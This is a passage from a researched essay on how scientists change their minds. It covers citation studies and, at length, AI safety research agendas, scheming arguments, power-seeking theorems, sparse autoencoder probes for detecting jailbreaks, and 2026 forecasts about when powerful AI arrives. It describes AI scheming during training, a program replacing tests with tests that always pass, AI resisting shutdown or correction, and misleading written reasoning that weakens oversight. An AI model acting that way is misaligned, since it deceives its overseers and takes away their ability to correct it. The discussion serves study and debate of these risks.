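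*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, found that the average reference was eight years old at the start of a forty-year career and twelve years old at the end. If a scientist kept citing only the same papers, their references would age by twelve months every year. The actual increase was about one month a year, which means that scientists replace most of the papers they cite with newer ones over their careers. This is hard to reconcile with Evans's comment, quoted by Steimer, that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

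Citing an old paper isn't necessarily a sign of resistance, either. Mathematicians cite the oldest literature of any field, and their references age fastest. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the lasting value of proofs. A 65-year-old mathematician may rely on a theorem from 1985 because it is still the right one for the problem.

The claim that older scientists fight new ideas is based on a program that sorted 236 million citations by purpose. Over a thirty-year career, the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15%, and critics were senior to the people they criticised more often than chance would predict. Critical citations are closer to a measure of belief than the age of a paper's references is. But the program counted any citation that contrasted or compared results as critical. Scientists with thirty years of results have more to compare, and they can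 also disagree with a new paper because it is wrong.

Other findings suggest that the delay comes from control of a field or from limited time. Pittwire reports that the team compared early drafts of papers with the published versions and found that senior reviewers pushed authors towards older references. Heads of laboratories had a similar influence on their own groups. Steimer notes that administration and reviewing also leave senior scientists less time to keep up with research. Evans compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. An audience like this can keep a scientist on an old topic without affecting what the scientist believes. Cui and colleagues had found that references age faster for scientists whose most cited paper came early in their careers, which fits Evans's comparison.

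Researchers who moved to a new institution, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues tended to cite newer work. If age alone caused the effect, these changes should make little difference. But the changes may not be the cause either, since people already curious about new work may be more willing to move.

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish. The number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as their number of papers raised to a power, which differs between people. For Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, the power was 0.72, so doubling his papers multiplied his fields by about 1.65. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi it was 0.23, so doubling his papers multiplied his fields by only about 1.17. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of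 at least forty years, the quarter who moved between fields most were about as disruptive late in their careers as the most specialised quarter had been early on. The frequent movers also published fewer papers, a trade-off much like the one in machine learning, where moving raised impact but lowered output.

The word "disruptive" needs care here. Both teams used an index based on later papers that cite either the study in question or the papers in its reference list:

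disruption = (papers citing only the study − papers citing both the study and its references) ÷ (all papers citing the study, its references or both)

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a study can get a positive score from just three later papers, which wouldn't make it revolutionary. If two cite the study but none of its references, and one cites both, the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. When they ranked countries with the data from the *Science* study, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest. More than half of the articles from each had positive scores, compared with 27% of those from China, although scientists in all three countries had similarly short careers on average. The index probably reflects local citation habits at least as much as new ideas.

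They also reject the claim that American science aged faster because the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. References were already getting older before then in both Britain and the United States. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about 0.3 years. These objections seriously weaken the claims about disruption and retirement, but they weaken the nostalgia effect less, because the age of a reference does not depend on the index.

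That leaves a modest but real tendency for scientists to stay attached to older literature. Cui and colleagues say they cannot identify its cause. Their evidence on reviewers suggests that reviewers have some control over what younger scientists cite, but the rest of their evidence fits slowly changing beliefs, limited time and public expectations about equally well.

### Separating the causes

None of these teams recorded beliefs, work and access to the field for the same people.

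| Study | Beliefs | Work | Access to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | No | Topics and methods, each year | Only who still published at two conferences |
| Gururaja and colleagues | Opinions, mostly in hindsight | From memory | Complaints about reviewers and funders |
| Azoulay and colleagues | No | Papers and grants in each subfield | Who entered after a death |
| Cui and colleagues | Only indirectly, from critical citations | References and topics | No |

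McDiarmid measured beliefs directly and found that psychologists with a mild stake in a finding updated almost as much as those with none. Together with the evidence from machine learning, this suggests that much of the delay in changing topic comes from something other than stubborn belief. This evidence is only suggestive, because those psychologists had little to lose.

The causes can also add up. Suppose a researcher takes two years to accept that a new method is better, three years to learn it and another year to get a paper past sceptical reviewers, so the first paper appears after six years. If a colleague with nothing invested would have accepted the method after one year, investment delayed the researcher's change of mind by one of those six years. A historian with only the publication dates might attribute all six years to stubbornness.

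One cause can also strengthen another. A researcher who expects hostile reviewers has less reason to spend three years retraining. If they don't retrain, they never try the new method themselves and miss the evidence that might have convinced them. The cost of switching then delays their change of mind, even though they respond correctly to all the evidence they see.

Funders need to know the cause of the delay because each cause calls for a different remedy. A retraining grant won't help someone who thinks the new method is a fad. If researchers are already convinced but retire in two years, another impressive experiment won't get them to switch. Azoulay and colleagues suggest limiting how much money one laboratory can receive, favouring first-time applicants and hiding authors' names from reviewers. Those measures could let outsiders into a field while its leading figures are still alive,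 but they would do little for a field like machine learning after 2012, where researchers who wanted to publish on deep learning already had a conference of their own.

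## Which safety agendas depend on how AI systems are built

Machine learning researchers who kept to their old topics after 2012 could see deep learning succeed, but AI safety researchers have to guess what future systems will be like, often years before anyone builds them. If they guess wrong, their proofs and experiments can be correct but of little use. To judge whether a safety researcher has kept an agenda for too long, we need to know which assumptions about AI it depends on and whether they still hold.

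### From goal-maximisers to language models

Before about 2017, people who wrote about the safety of advanced AI often imagined an agent with an explicit goal. A programmer would write a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and the agent would choose the actions it expected to score highest. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated the problem with such an agent using the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. If the broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, and more water raises the chance that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%, the broom will keep pouring, because flooding the room doesn't lower its score.

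Language models get their abilities differently. They first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and can then write by producing what they predict. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing is how to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. A pretrained model needs no such motive to write what a person would write.

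Developers then use reinforcement learning. In one form, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common, with a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained model. In a newer form, the model attempts mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a computer can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. This improves the model's reasoning and its ability to carry out long tasks. The strongest AI systems of December 2026 were still language models trained in these ways.

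Byrnes thinks imitation of people accounted for about 99% of a language model's abilities in 2025. He illustrates this with invented odds of producing a difficult proof: one in 10^50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after practice on checkable tasks. Pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, so these odds put imitation's share at about 95%. The remaining 5% matters because it turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one, and much of it comes from practice on checkable tasks, which rewards success however the model achieves it.

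### Three candidates for the next change

One possible change is for models to reason in numbers instead of words. Language models already compute with long lists of numbers, but to reason through many steps they write words and read them back, which lets people follow the reasoning. A model could instead pass the numbers directly from one step to the next. That might be more efficient, because words lose detail, but people could no longer read the reasoning. Researchers have built experimental models that do this. The leading models in late 2026 still wrote out their reasoning in words, although the words may leave out things that influenced the answer.

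Continual learning would let a system keep changing its own connection strengths as it works, as people do when they learn on the job. Byrnes says language models can accumulate new knowledge only within the text in front of them or when developers retrain them. The usual substitute is to let a model keep notes, which carry information forward without changing the model itself.

The third candidate is a world model of the kind LeCun's company is building, which would let a system try out plans before acting. DeepMind's MuZero already does this for board games and simple video games, but no world model with broader uses had displaced language models by December 2026.

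Byrnes expects language models to give way to "brain-like AGI", his term for AI that learns continually and plans with a world model. It would resemble MuZero more than a language model, and would get all its behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks this would be a much bigger change than the one that produced today's language models.

### What each agenda assumes

| Agenda | Core assumption | Change that would undo it |
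|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of ideal agents) | Powerful AI will resemble a goal-maximiser closely enough for the theorems to apply | Powerful AI that remains a collection of habits, with no stable goal behind them |
| Value learning (getting a machine to learn what people want) | Designers need a special method to turn human wishes into a goal for the machine | AI that picks up a usable account of those wishes from ordinary text |
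| Interpretability (working out what a network computes from its internal numbers) | The numbers contain patterns that people can identify, and the network holds still long enough to study | New internal designs, or continual learning that alters the network faster than people can study it |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model does its important thinking in words, and the words are honest | Reasoning in hidden numbers, or training that teaches models to write misleading reasoning |
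| Debate and other help for human supervisors | Checking work is much easier than doing it, and trustworthy helpers are available | Continual learning that gives the AI months of knowledge its supervisors lack |
| Training a model's character | Good habits from human text and ratings survive later training | Reinforcement learning strong enough to replace those habits, or AI that never imitated people |

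Few of these changes would completely destroy an agenda. An interpretability researcher might have to rebuild their tools for a new kind of network but would keep much of their skill. Value learning was always partly about learning goals rather than writing them by hand. MIRI's 2017 agenda, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), compared learning human intentions to learning to recognize cats. Nobody can write a rule that identifies every cat, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and MIRI hoped that a system could learn people's intentions the same way. Language models have arguably learned some of them without MIRI's methods.

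Debate and related schemes can depend heavily on the assumption that a decision can be checked on its own. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who could not have found the right answer alone judges between them. In related schemes, a weaker AI that people trust checks a sample of a stronger AI's decisions. Byrnes objects that sampling saves little work if the stronger AI has spent six months building up a company strategy. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions and each takes an hour to check on its own. Checking a 0.1% sample, or one decision, then takes one hour. But if the checker first has to learn six months of background, about 1,000 working hours, that check takes about 1,001 hours.

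He probably overstates the problem, because an accountant can find fraud without learning to run the business, and a supervisor could require the AI to keep clear records. Still, continual learning would make supervision harder and change the AI while people were relying on earlier checks.

A change in how AI systems are built can hurt one safety agenda and help another. If reinforcement learning replaced imitation as the main source of AI's abilities, training a model's character would become much harder, but agent foundations would become more relevant because the systems would look more like the goal-maximisers it studies. Agendas that would fail for different reasons therefore protect the field in the way Kitcher described. A funder who backed only agendas suited to today's models would lose that protection.

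### Does the older theory describe systems nobody built?

Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Alex Turner think much of the older theory is about imaginary machines and misleads people about real ones. Their strongest arguments concern scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it plans to pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming describes a counting argument for expecting it. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to behave well in training, but only a few specific goals would lead an AI to behave well sincerely. Since there are more possible schemers than sincere AIs, training seems likely to produce a schemer.

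Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Nearly all the rules that fit those 992 examples give wrong answers almost everywhere else, but networks still learn to add numbers they have not seen. Networks can follow the bad rules, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. But ordinary training strongly tends to find better rules, so the number of bad ones is very weak evidence about which rule a network will learn.

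Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI has a "goal slot", a separate part that holds its goal and directs the rest. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second program chooses the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the language model proposed far more plans, the old theory might predict ruthless choices, such as blackmailing the managers into cancelling all surgery. Belrose and Pope expect odd but harmless ones instead, such as cleaning the operating room forever, because the second program learned from ordinary hospital plans and would give its best scores to exaggerated versions of them.

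Turner makes a related point about reward. In *Superintelligence*, an influential 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that try to maximise their reward signal. Turner replies that in the methods developers mostly use, reward controls how strongly training reinforces what the system just did, so a system can learn from reward without trying to maximise it. Critics answer that Bostrom had other methods in mind, and that programs that plan ahead by predicting reward are closer to what he described.

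These arguments seriously weaken the counting argument, but scheming could still be likely for other reasons. Turner explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and developers now train such systems. Belrose and Pope say that virtually all AI systems learn to mimic some set of training data. But when a model practises on checkable tasks, that data includes its own successful attempts, which nobody chose in advance. Byrnes gives the example of a program that must pass a set of tests and does so by replacing them with ones that always pass. If the developer doesn't notice, training reinforces the cheating.

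Pope and Belrose nevertheless put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1%, according to Byrnes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. To justify a figure that low, they need positive evidence that reinforcement learning will go well, as well as a case against the older arguments.

### Do the old problems apply to any capable AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger never depended on hand-written goals. An AI that could cure cancer or run a large company would have to make plans and find ways around obstacles, whatever was happening inside it. People who wanted to switch it off or change it would be among those obstacles. If its aims were even slightly wrong, the abilities that made it useful would also help it resist correction.

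Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but people who understand this still use contraception, because knowing what evolution selected for does not make them want it. Developers could likewise select for helpful behaviour and get an AI that understands what they intended but has different goals. Soares calls the most dangerous stage the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not. One reason to expect this is that an AI can correct false beliefs when plans based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects bad aims.

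This position is attractive mainly because it is general, and would still apply if developers replaced language models with another kind of AI. But a theory that applies to every capable AI may make few predictions about the ones we can study. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for containing no theory that data could refute. Good behaviour by current models counts for little under their position, which holds that these models are not yet capable enough to gain by behaving badly.

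Byrnes shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism but thinks the design still matters. Evolution gave people drives such as hunger, and those drives then shaped what each person came to want. He expects programmers to choose an AI's basic drives directly, which removes one of these two steps, although he thinks nobody yet knows which drives to choose. He also thinks a superintelligent AI could care about how it acts as well as about results, as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend. John von Neumann was brilliant without being a pure maximiser of anything. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that all capable goal-seekers pose some danger, the danger could vary a lot between designs.

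### Is work on today's models the fragile bet?

John Wentworth argues that most safety researchers make the opposite mistake of being too attached to current systems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice tries to get a model to reveal everything it knows, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, gets some small results, and keeps his enthusiasm and his funding.

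This selection could greatly change which problems a field works on, even if everyone in it reasoned well. If 100 people started on hard problems and 40% of those remaining quit each year, about 8 would be left after five years. If another 100 started on easier problems and only 10% quit each year, about 59 would be left. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining researchers would then be working on the easier problems.

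Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easier problems were also the important ones. He mostly assumes they are not, and leaves the argument to other essays. His model therefore shows how the field could have gone wrong, but it is not evidence that it did. A later reviewer of his essay objected that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly choosing problems that people can solve. Wentworth also thinks researchers "flinch away" from hard problems and then rationalise doing so, and that anyone who loses one rationalisation will promptly find another. He may be right about some people, but on this account even a good defence of someone's research would look like another rationalisation.

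In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. He thinks language models will never reach it, and his main evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. The brain's design fits in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it allowed humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. He thinks that once researchers find a similar method and it starts to look impressive, they might need from zero to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. Safety researchers who had specialised in language models would then have almost no time to start again.

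The brain shows that another method is possible, but it doesn't show that language models will fail, and Byrnes says he won't argue for that claim in the essay. He thought language models would help to find the next kind of AI only in the way that software libraries and search engines do. One of his own examples now counts against this. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to illustrate how an idea can stay hidden despite a large reward for finding it. Alpöge and Claude completed a proof in November 2026, which shows that a language model can help to find ideas that had eluded people for more than a century. That makes it more likely that language models will do much of the work of finding their own successor. If they do, their safety matters even if Byrnes is right that something else will replace them.

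In 2016, when language models were still weak, Paul Christiano had argued for studying existing methods. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that developers would build "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that requires no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Most proposals for aligning it did not depend on details that nobody knew yet, so researchers could start straight away. He also calculated how much more valuable their work could be if they knew the right design in advance. If the most likely design has probability *p* and work on one design is useless for all the others, the first piece of work would be at most 1/*p* times as valuable. When *p* is 40%, the limit is 2.5 times.

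Christiano also argued that prosaic AGI deserved more attention than its probability alone would warrant. He guessed that an hour of alignment work might matter ten times as much if AI arrived within about 15 years, and prosaic AGI was more likely in that case because there would be less time for new ideas. For example, if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, and it is prosaic in half of those cases but only a tenth of the others, the overall chance of prosaic AGI is 18%. When the early cases count ten times as much, prosaic AGI makes up 39% of the weighted total.

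The evidence so far favours Christiano, because the strongest systems use familiar ingredients on a much larger scale. But he expected superhuman prosaic AI to come mainly from reinforcement learning, and imitating text has mattered far more than he suggested. His limit on how much is lost by not knowing the right design also assumes that it is among the known candidates. If developers build something nobody has thought of, work on the likeliest known design could be worth nothing, which is what Byrnes fears. Christiano answered that any AGI would probably share many techniques with prosaic AI, so some of the work would carry over.

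### Should GPT-4 have changed MIRI's mind?

In 2023, Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His essay distinguishes three things that people easily confuse: an AI understanding human values, people having a usable function for scoring how good any outcome is, and an AI caring about human values and acting on them. MIRI called achieving the second solving the value identification problem.

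Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He argues that MIRI thought the other two problems would both be hard, and that GPT-4 had made good progress on one of them, value identification. In one of Yudkowsky's old parables, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. GPT-4 would recognize that the person didn't mean this and would give that answer when asked, so people could in principle use its answers as the function they needed. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

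Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. He took the parable to be about how much complicated detail designers would have to get into an AI's preferences, and argued that a model's ability to describe that detail does not put it there. Another participant pointed out that a very short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, could be part of the AI itself and see everything the AI was considering.

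Yudkowsky was somewhat encouraged by language models because human sentences might become an essential part of how AI thinks. But he called this a small update and thought the success of deep learning was much worse news, because people understand so little of what happens inside the networks. His reason for encouragement would disappear if models began to reason in hidden numbers instead of sentences.

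Soares added that the hard part of specifying values is finding a goal that stays good when something far more capable than a person pursues it to the limit, not answering everyday moral questions. For example, if people would approve of a result that only looks good, a goal based on their approval would lead the AI to deceive them.

A small calculation shows how both sides could respond correctly to GPT-4 and still disagree. Suppose that alignment is easy only if specifying values and making an AI care about them are both easy, and that the two are independent. Both readers in the table start with a 50% chance that specifying values is hard, and lower it to 10% after GPT-4.

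| | Chance that making AI care is hard | Chance that alignment is hard, before GPT-4 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who worries mainly about caring | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Reader who worries less about caring | 30% | 65% | 37% |

The first reader moves by 8 percentage points and the second by 28, so the first can look stubborn without having made a mistake. Soares said he thought choosing a good goal was less than a fifth of the problem, which would make him like the first reader.

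MIRI's researchers did not record these probabilities in advance, and the written evidence is mixed, even within a single paper by Soares on value learning. In the abstract, he warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them, which fits what he says now. But he also wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which supports Barnett.

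The evidence about timing is clearer. In 2010, someone commented that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." MIRI's Rob Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said this had changed some of their models of AI. Barnett was therefore right that GPT-4 was evidence against part of what MIRI had believed, but he did not show that it should have made MIRI much more optimistic overall.

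A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply. He said that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to follow its instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, but that language models usually do what the user meant. Byrnes largely agrees about the models of that time but expects the older problem to return. If an AI gets its desires from a reward function written in code, it will learn from what the code rewards, even if the programmer meant something else.

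### What observation would divide the sides

The sides disagree about whether a language model's good behaviour will last when training rewards success more strongly and the model has more to gain by behaving badly. They already agree that language models understand human values, so more evidence of this won't settle the dispute.

Developers could test this by giving copies of one pretrained model the same character training, then different amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks. They would first fix any tasks that accidentally reward cheating. After training, they would put each copy in unfamiliar situations where cheating or deceiving people would help it succeed and where it had no reason to suspect a test. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to make models more competent but also more prone to scheming, although he isn't sure how far better methods could reduce the scheming.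 If Belrose and Pope are right, behaviour should mostly follow the examples in training, so fixing the tasks should remove most of the cheating and deception.

Suppose the pessimists give an 80% chance that bad behaviour would increase, and the optimists give 30%. If it did not increase, the likelihood ratio would favour the optimists by 3.5 to one, and someone who was 85% confident in the pessimistic view should drop to 62%. An increase would favour the pessimists by about 2.7 to one.

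Some pessimists would say that a good result proves little, because a skilled schemer might recognise the test and behave well. If they gave a 50% chance of seeing no increase even though the danger was real, the same result should lower their confidence only from 85% to 80%. That position is coherent, but it means that a bad result would support them less than they might think. They could make the test more informative by saying beforehand which signs inside the network would show that a model had recognised it, so that interpretability researchers could look for them.

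A few people in the Barnett discussion did name results in advance. Vojta Kovarik said he would update his views if developers could stop users from tricking language models into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters. Soares predicted that if developers trained the next generation of models only on data from before 1990, the models would not work out for themselves that a superintelligence should have an indirect goal, such as whatever people would want after careful thought. He considered this only loosely related to the main question, but the prediction can be tested.

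None of these tests would settle whether work on language models is itself the fragile bet, since Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to be the dangerous one. His clearest prediction on that point is that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. A single success would prove him wrong. Each year without one would support him only slightly, because people who expect language models to succeed could still say the models need more time.

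## How safety researchers have changed their minds so far

Several AI safety researchers have given up or cut back a research agenda, and some have publicly explained when and why. We can often tell from their accounts what they had invested, what evidence they responded to, and whether they changed their credence, their work or only their public stance.

### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then in early 2017 moved much of its effort to new research directions that involved more engineering. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), this research had made limited progress by December 2020, and MIRI's research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In a statement that MIRI shared, Soares wrote more bluntly that the new directions had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them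 as their main effort.

By then MIRI had spent nearly four years on this work, and it had projected a total budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020. The evidence was MIRI's own slow progress, and we don't know when that began to disappoint Soares and Yudkowsky, so four years is only an upper limit on the delay in changing their minds.

MIRI had to give up less than its admission might suggest. It already believed that alignment was extremely hard, and the failure of its own attempt fits that belief. It also stayed interested in the theory of agents, and the research it highlighted that year included two new mathematical frameworks for studying them.

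In January 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a long period. This was a large change for an organisation known for technical research, though it continued to support some. MIRI had also changed its work before. By its own account, it built communities from about 2006 to 2012, before it turned to agent foundations. These changes make MIRI look flexible, but its existing beliefs about the danger mostly grew stronger.

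### Turner and the power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner changed his mind about something more central to his own work. As a doctoral student he wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* with four co-authors, and he explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). The paper's theorems show that, under certain conditions, an agent that always chooses the best possible actions for its reward function will keep its options open for most reward functions, which usually means staying switched on.

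The argument is based on counting outcomes. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we score all ten outcomes at random, the best one will be among the nine 90% of the time. Nine in ten such agents would therefore avoid being switched off, although nobody gave them a desire to survive. A second paper extended the result to many agents that don't choose perfectly.

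Turner wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024) that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on these theorems. He called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments and gave his own two papers as examples. He rejected the assumption that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that tries to maximise its reward, though he had not found a mistake in the proofs. Unless training amounts to giving a perfect planner a random goal, the share of reward functions that favour staying on is little evidence of what a trained network will do.

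Turner had invested his doctoral research and much of his reputation in the theorems. He changed his mind in stages. When he announced the second paper, which a leading conference accepted in 2022, he was already more excited about a different theory of how AI systems acquire their goals, and he worried that sharing the result would reinforce a misleading picture. He publicly rejected the theorems' main use about two and a half years after the podcast. By then his credence, work and public stance had all changed, although he remained proud of the first paper as mathematics. His evidence came mostly from looking more closely at how training algorithms use reward, which he could have done before he wrote the first paper. Like Inzlicht, he also had a rival theory to adopt.

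Turner's new optimism did not extend to AI trained for a very long time on tasks that reward only the outcome, and he told a reader that such training could be a very bad idea. Developers have since moved towards that kind of training, so his reversal is a weaker reason for optimism now than it was in 2024.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction after an experiment. Each of a language model's internal numbers usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a list of these numbers as accurately as possible by combining only a few entries from a much longer list. Researchers hoped that each entry, called a latent, would correspond to one concept that a person could name.

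The team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders and had released a large set of them for other researchers to use. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the autoencoders' latents against, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a different test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be competitive at some useful task.

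The task was to detect when a user wants something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to break its rules. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different collections, including jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Sparse autoencoders should have had an advantage here, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts seems less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples.

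The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. It was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single latent failed to learn the training examples, while one that used about 20 latents learned them but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

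Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said they would not have changed direction because of it alone. Other teams had found similar problems when they used sparse autoencoders to detect concepts, remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. A run of modest results can add up. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that a method will be a breakthrough, and four independent results are each twice as likely if it won't be. The researcher's confidence should fall to 67%, then 50%, 33% and 20%. The real results were less independent than that, because two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote one of the other studies, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

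The team then reduced its work on improving sparse autoencoders and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in them. Sparse autoencoders had been the field's hot topic for only about a year and a half, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, so the team changed its mind quickly. But the change was also easy to make, because the researchers stayed in interpretability and turned to related problems, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept sparse autoencoders as a tool and said they might return to them if somebody solved the main problems.

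### Researchers who held firm

Some researchers saw the same negative results and still defend sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, accept that the method may be worse at working with known concepts, but argue that it is especially good at discovering unknown ones. A linear probe for a known concept, such as harmful intent, needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal something that nobody thought to look for.

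The DeepMind team's experience gives this some support. Its autoencoders helped it notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its training data differed in their formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar results with simpler methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more serious problem. In artificial data whose true features were known, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A tool that misses this many features can still find something new, but it can't show that a model contains nothing else of concern.

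Researchers can also keep working on a method without believing that its current version works. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of sparse autoencoders, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones "are great". This is Laudan's distinction between pursuit and acceptance.

Evan Hubinger, a prominent defender of the view that training could produce schemers, kept that view for a different reason. According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that nobody can predict what a network will learn by counting the functions it could compute. But he said his own argument had always relied on counting the settings of the network's connection strengths, or on a mathematical principle that favours shorter programs.

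The difference matters because many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose ten behaviours fit the training data and nine of them are bad. If each bad behaviour comes from one setting and the good one comes from 91, then 90% of the behaviours are bad but only 9% of the settings are. The bad behaviours could equally be the ones that come from many settings. Turner replied that nobody understands networks well enough to count their settings, and that Hubinger agrees.

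Our only account of this exchange is Turner's. If Hubinger had always counted settings, the criticism did not apply to his argument and gave him little reason to change his mind. If he changed the argument to keep the conclusion, he would look more like someone defending his investment. Hubinger's writing from before the dispute is better evidence of which happened than either man's later description.

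### Forecasts that moved in 2026

The changes of mind from 2026 with the clearest dates are about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, had moved his forecast well past that date. He thought a leading company would probably still need its human programmers until late 2029.

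Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought this forecast forward to mid-2028 in their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They relied heavily on measurements by the evaluator METR of the longest programming tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also reduced the task length he thought AI would need to reach from three years to one. At 4 months per doubling, the second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. That change was a judgement based on how impressive one new model seemed, so readers can check it less easily than the doubling time.

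In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their forecasts had barely moved (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

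These researchers report their forecasts regularly, even when little has changed, which is rare and useful. But their November update moved the forecast back to the date that had made them famous, so they had no reputational reason to resist it. Their earlier move towards 2029 is better evidence that they follow the data when it contradicts the forecast they are known for.

Benjamin Todd's admission was also fairly easy to make. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his forecasts with what had happened and concluded that progress had been faster than he expected. He did this publicly, but the mistake he found makes his original argument look stronger.

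The table summarises the changes of mind. "Delay" is the time from the start of the investment, or from the earlier public position, to the public change, because it is rarely clear from the accounts when the first doubts arose.

| Case | Investment | Evidence | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2020 | Main research programme and much of its budget | Its own slow progress | Nearly 4 years | Credence in the programme, work and public stance |
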